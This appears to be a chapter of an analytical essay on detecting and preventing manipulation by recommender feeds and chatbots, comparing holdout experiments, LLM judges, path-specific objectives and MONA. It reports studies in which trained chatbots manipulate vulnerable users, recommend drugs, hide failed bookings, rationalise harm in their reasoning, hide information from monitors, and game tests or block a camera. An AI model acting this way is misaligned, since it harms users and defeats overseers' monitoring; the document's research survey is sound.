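Hiding information from a learner can work well when someone enforces it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a test set, the data researchers hold back to measure a model's performance. A model would score higher if it learned the answers in the test set, but it can't act on this incentive because researchers keep those answers out of its training. A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings can't protect them from it in this way, because the ratings carry information about what wins people over.

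## What monitoring can replace, and what it can miss

The case against Premise 4, that people can rely on the difficulty of RL without further checks, doesn't depend on how soon training will improve. Nobody has published a measurement of the safety margin for a deployed system, and a company can work out in advance how long a check would take. Reading 149 conversations at ten minutes each, for example, takes about 25 hours. The harm from manipulation that nobody notices has no such limit, because a popular feed or chatbot can repeat it with millions of people for years.

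Checks can also do harm if a manipulative system passes them, because its developers and users may then trust it more. So the case for monitoring depends on what each method can detect.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

A company would ideally know how a new feed will change people before anyone uses it. In their 2022 study of simulated users, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this from the records of an existing feed:

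1. Train a model to infer a person's current preferences from what the feed has offered her and what she has chosen. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so training scores the model on how well the inferred preferences predict her next choice.
2. Let the new feed offer a selection to the simulated person, and use the model to simulate her choice.
3. Add the selection and the choice to her record, infer her preferences again, and continue for as many steps as the forecast should cover.
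4. Do this for many people and see where their preferences go.

In the simulation, a model trained on 7,500 ten-step records inferred preferences almost as well as an exact calculation from the true rules. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. When that assumption was partly wrong, the inferences were only slightly worse. The model also predicted choices less accurately, which a company could notice in real data.

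A predicted change isn't bad in itself, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore compare it with "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that a random feed would produce, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance D is the sum, over all steps, of

(value of the chosen item under her actual preferences) − (its value under the safe ones)

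A large D means she enjoys things she would not have enjoyed without the feed's influence. If the safe shift is no change, D in that study was 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57 for the long-horizon recommender and 5.71 − 1.99 = 3.72 for the myopic one.

Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a company would never have. When the user model had to estimate everything, D for the same long-horizon recommender was 5.58 − 1.28 = 4.30, little more than half the true value. Compared with the random feed, the estimate was 3.53 and the true value 8.58. The estimates still ranked the recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences above the one without it, so they could help a company choose between two versions. But they are a poor guide to whether a version is safe enough, because they can understate a large shift by half.

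The likely reason is that a new feed can lead people into situations that the old records don't cover. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues hope that records from many different feeds would help. They also accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will flag some harmless changes too. It could give the same warning about a feed that gets someone interested in cooking as about one that hardens their political views, and a person would have to tell the two apart.

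### Comparing people over time

Once a feed is in use, a company can run an experiment much like the one Groff proposed. The company randomly selects some users, called a holdout group, to stay on an older or simpler version while everyone else gets the new one. The comparison can last a year, long enough to include the thirty-evening campaign and what follows it.

If the holdout group sees an older version of the feed that polarizes people as much as the new one, the comparison won't detect the polarization. A chronological feed without personalization comes closer to the inaction policy in the formal model. Even then, the measured difference will often be smaller than the true effect, because friends share posts across the groups and people who make content adapt it to whatever the main feed promotes.

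Surveying the same people before and after reduces noise in the same way as predicting their clicks. If people's answers to a political question have a correlation of 0.8 with their answers a year later, the first answer accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the second, so a company needs only 36% as many people to detect a given effect as it would without the first survey.

In a survey, the choice of question matters more than the number of respondents. A survey that asks whether users are satisfied would count Bob as satisfied even after the feed had influenced him to believe conspiracy theories. A company could ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would object to, keep the answers and compare them with what happens. If Bob later withdrew his objection, the company would have to choose between his earlier and later views. Carroll and colleagues found no satisfactory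 rule for that choice in their 2024 comparison of eight objectives, but the survey would still alert the company to the change. It would miss people who left because the feed upset them, unless the company also surveyed former users.

Google DeepMind has used a short version of this design with chatbots. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Researchers measure each participant's attitude, randomly assign her to talk to a model or to make decisions from fixed information cards without AI, and then measure her attitude and behavior again (Google DeepMind, 2026).

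The studies measure both propensity, how often a model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, how much people's beliefs or behavior change compared with the group without AI. Both measures are necessary because a sound argument can also change someone's mind, and a clumsy lie may not persuade anyone. Researchers would also have to bring people back for many conversations and survey them again months later to detect slow change.

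### Testing a model while it trains

Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and run the same test conversations on each. They can then look for a trend as well as a failure. Suppose a model manipulates the user in 5 of 1,000 test conversations at one checkpoint and 10 at the next. That difference could easily be chance. If the counts at the next two checkpoints are 20 and 40, chance is no longer a good explanation, although the model still behaves well in 96% of the conversations.

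In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, so such a test could have caught it early. But behavior doesn't always change gradually. The recommender retrained on data from Bob, for example, began to convert him in the third round with no earlier change in its behavior. Its estimate of the value of exposing him had already risen, so checking its predictions would have given warning. A company can make this check between rounds if its recommender makes explicit predictions.

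Tests of this kind measure what training has found, but not the safety margin, which also depends on what the objective rewards. To estimate the margin, a developer could start a research copy with the suspected strategy already in place, train it on simulated users, and see whether it keeps the strategy. A copy that often exposes Bob from the beginning would keep doing so, which would show that the reward favors exposure even if ordinary training never reaches that strategy. If the copy loses the strategy, the reward probably doesn't favor it, at least with those simulated users.

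### Tests that the manipulative chatbots passed

Many developers would first try a standard benchmark, which is much cheaper than a holdout group. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots three public ones:

- In a sycophancy test with 1,070 quiz questions, the user sometimes suggests an answer.
- Another sycophancy test asks for feedback on 210 arguments, poems and math solutions, and the user sometimes says that he likes the work or wrote it.
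- A toxicity test has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each and checks the results for toxic language.

Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same on the benchmarks as before training. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores showed no difference. Chatbots given extra safety training alongside the user feedback scored as less harmful, although their behavior in therapy conversations had barely improved. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the extra training worked.

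The benchmarks missed the harmful behavior because they contain nobody like the gambler who wants permission to steal, though the behavior could spread to new kinds of conversation. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when a particular cue is present. When they asked, a trained chatbot said it is never excusable to recommend substance use, yet it recommended methamphetamine to a user whose profile described him as dependent on its advice.

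A paired test works better for this kind of behavior. The tester keeps the conversation the same, changes one detail of the user's profile and compares the replies. Williams and colleagues did this with the methamphetamine user. When they replaced his dependent traits with a willingness to examine his addiction, the chatbot urged him to stay clean. But the tester has to guess which detail matters. A tester who varied only gullibility, age and income would have missed the chatbot that had learned to exploit people who like red.

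### Reading a sample of conversations

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by reading a random sample of real conversations. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful case, because the chance that it includes none is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5%.

A reader still has to recognize the harm. If she notices it 80% of the time, she has to read 186 conversations to have the same chance of catching a harmful one.

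A language model can judge far more conversations than a person can, but it will miss some harmful ones and flag some harmless ones. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and that a judge catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 160 harmful conversations and 98 harmless ones. About 62% of its flags would be right, which is good enough for a person to review them all.

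The picture gets worse as harm becomes rarer:

| Harmful conversations | Random sample for a 95% chance of including one | Share of the judge's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 62% |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 | 14% |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | 1.6% |

The lowest row may be the realistic one for a general chatbot. In the therapy experiment, 2% of the users were gameable, but every conversation was about a harmful temptation. If only one conversation in a hundred is about such a temptation, about 0.02% of all conversations are harmful. A developer who knows this can sample only conversations about gambling, drugs and similar topics, which brings the rate back to 2% and the sample back to 149. This doesn't help with harm on a topic that nobody thought of, which must still be found at the rate in the lowest row.

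The invented judge may also detect manipulation better than real ones do. Williams and colleagues found that language models could identify open encouragement in the therapy and political conversations but often missed subtle steering in the conversations about bookings and risky actions. Their judge labeled encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when its input also showed that the user was gullible. A company that hides user profiles from its judge to protect privacy would therefore miss some of the harm.

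Even a perfect judge of single conversations would miss slow changes in preferences. If a chatbot moves someone's view by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale each evening, her view will have moved by 10 points after 100 evenings, more than elite debaters achieved in one conversation. Yet each conversation might contain only a mild remark that any friend could have made. Similarly, each post in the feed's political campaign may be an ordinary opinion that many people share. Only a comparison over time, such as a survey with a holdout group, could detect the change.

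### When the monitor becomes part of training

If a judge can recognize harmful conversations, it can be used to keep them out of training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One asked the judge a general question about harm, and another gave it a longer list of principles. The strictest had it rate harm from 1 to 5 and removed every conversation rated above 2. The last kept the harmful conversations in training as examples of what not to do.

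The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't help. They fell short for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, most of what passed the filter was harmless, yet the chatbots still learned from borderline cases to be consistently harmful. A filter removes the worst conversations, but the more indulgent reply can still get the better rating in those that remain, so training still pushes the chatbot toward indulgence.

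In the booking conversations, filtering led the chatbot to talk people out of booking instead of lying to them. The judge let much of this steering through, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions defined hiding such an error from the user as deception.

Mixing in safety data worked less well. The chatbots learned much of the harmful behavior even when up to 75% of their training data came from collections of safe and unsafe replies.

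These results suggest that a developer should keep at least one judge out of training and use it only for checks, as researchers hold back a test set, so that training can't adapt to that judge's verdicts. Using a different kind of model, or people, for the checks would still help, because two similar judges probably overlook the same things.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In their reasoning, the trained chatbots justified what training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. When chatbots had to explain a harmful reply after giving it, they defended it as harmless. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. They examined examples but did not count cases, so the study doesn't show how often the reasoning would have fooled a monitor.

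Asking the booking chatbot for its reasoning also changed its behavior. Without that request, it typically pretended that the booking had worked. When asked for its reasoning, it invented nothing but still didn't mention the error. The version that the researchers could observe most closely therefore behaved somewhat differently from the one that users would have met. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

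### Scoring actions as if people had not changed

Developers could also change the objective so that manipulation no longer brings extra reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this idea to "delicate state", meaning parts of the world where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate damage is easy, such as a person's political beliefs. They train the system only on the part of the reward that doesn't come from changing those beliefs, so they don't have to define which beliefs are good.

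Let Z be the delicate state, a an action and ā a default action, such as showing a random article. Ordinary training maximizes the expected reward R(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the state that results from a. A path-specific objective instead uses R(a, Z_ā), which scores the action as if the person had developed as she would have under the default.

In a simple example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long route earns 1. A short route earns 10, but a man is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats his position as fixed, the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If he falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route, because it responds to his position without trying to change it.

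Under this objective, the invented feed would no longer gain from the political campaign. Its score would include the clicks lost during the campaign but not the extra clicks from hardened interests, since her interests would not have hardened under the default. Over any horizon of thirty evenings or more, the campaign would score 60 clicks lower than leaving her alone.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in the news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the delicate state. The selection process still copied the most successful recommenders, but it scored them as if they had not changed users' interests. Interests drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

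The drift did not stop, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even a random recommender changed their interests somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand many competing influences, but they consider stability hard to prove. reallyeli suspected that real feeds radicalize people as a by-product of pursuing immediate clicks, and the method would not stop a feed from doing this.

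The objective also requires an estimate of how people would have developed under the default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the feed's influence. A company would need a user model like the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed, with the same risk of large errors. So before it could remove the incentive, the company would have to do much of the measurement that monitoring requires.

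### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach to long campaigns. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The system learns to choose the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Training ignores all rewards from later steps. The system can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea.

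The researchers compared this with ordinary RL in three tasks:

- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.
- **Loans.** A language model had to summarize an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary. Nationality predicted the right answer. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to convey it through the tone of the summary, and the MONA model did not.
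- **Boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Ordinary RL taught it to block the camera and push in two.

Only the grid world task has more than two steps, and none of the tasks involves changing what a person wants. The results are evidence that MONA can prevent strategies in which one step sets up a later one, and a long campaign of manipulation needs such a strategy.

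MONA would therefore deliberately impose a limit that now exists by accident because RL is difficult. Better exploration or credit assignment would not weaken that limit in the same way, since training with MONA never credits an early step with later rewards. But MONA does not address harmful behavior that succeeds in a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, so MONA would not have prevented the flattery that users rewarded immediately. They also note that the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether an action is a good idea.

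A short horizon can create its own problems, as Carroll and colleagues showed with clickbait. In a feed trained with MONA, the overseer's disapproval of a misleading headline would have to outweigh the extra clicks the headline brings that evening.

The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model complete each application and used the result as approval. The model again learned to hint at nationality. YouTube's 2016 recommender had a similar structure because its predictions came from later watch time. A company that adopts the short horizon could still lose the protection by training its overseer on retention data.

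Kuaishou's system learned from return visits how to bring people back. A feed trained with MONA, which gives up such data, could learn only methods that an overseer recognized as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that MONA will also miss good strategies that surprise people.

The quality of the approval may be the larger practical problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's released data that neural networks cheated at a rate of 91.5% with ordinary RL. With MONA, the rate was 0%, and 99.9% of attempts went as intended. MONA's approvals in that data came from an ideal overseer. When Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples, the best version again produced no cheating, but only 11.9% of attempts went as intended.

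His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely finishes the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it. The lack of observed cheating may therefore be due to limited learning, the same kind of safety margin that monitoring is supposed to replace. A longer run could test this.

For current systems, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommend more monitoring before resorting to MONA. They expect monitoring to become insufficient later, because a capable system trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. In the loan task, the model hid nationality from a monitor that penalized any mention of it, which shows that a monitor can miss hidden information. The task is weaker evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide it. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions,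 the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think it was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

### What the law and companies require

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect. It could therefore cover a system whose developer never meant to distort anyone's behavior, though it is debatable whether techniques that a feed learned from clicks count as "purposefully" manipulative. To prove a distorting effect, a regulator would need evidence of how people would have behaved otherwise, which a holdout group provides.

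Among companies' own commitments, Google DeepMind's safety framework addresses manipulation directly. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the framework's list of dangerous capabilities in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. In March 2026, the company still described this capability level as exploratory.

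The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, next to cyberattacks and biological weapons. That category fits a political campaign that uses a chatbot to deceive voters, but it fits less well when training on thumbs-up ratings teaches a chatbot to encourage a user's gambling, because nobody has misused the chatbot. The human studies could still detect some of this manipulation, since they measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much people change.

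*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary on the framework's April 2026 version, describes that version as an improvement but criticizes its reliance on the company's internal judgment, with little external accountability. Outsiders would struggle to provide that accountability without the company's help, because the checks most likely to expose targeted manipulation need conversations like those in training, and holdout groups need control over what users see.
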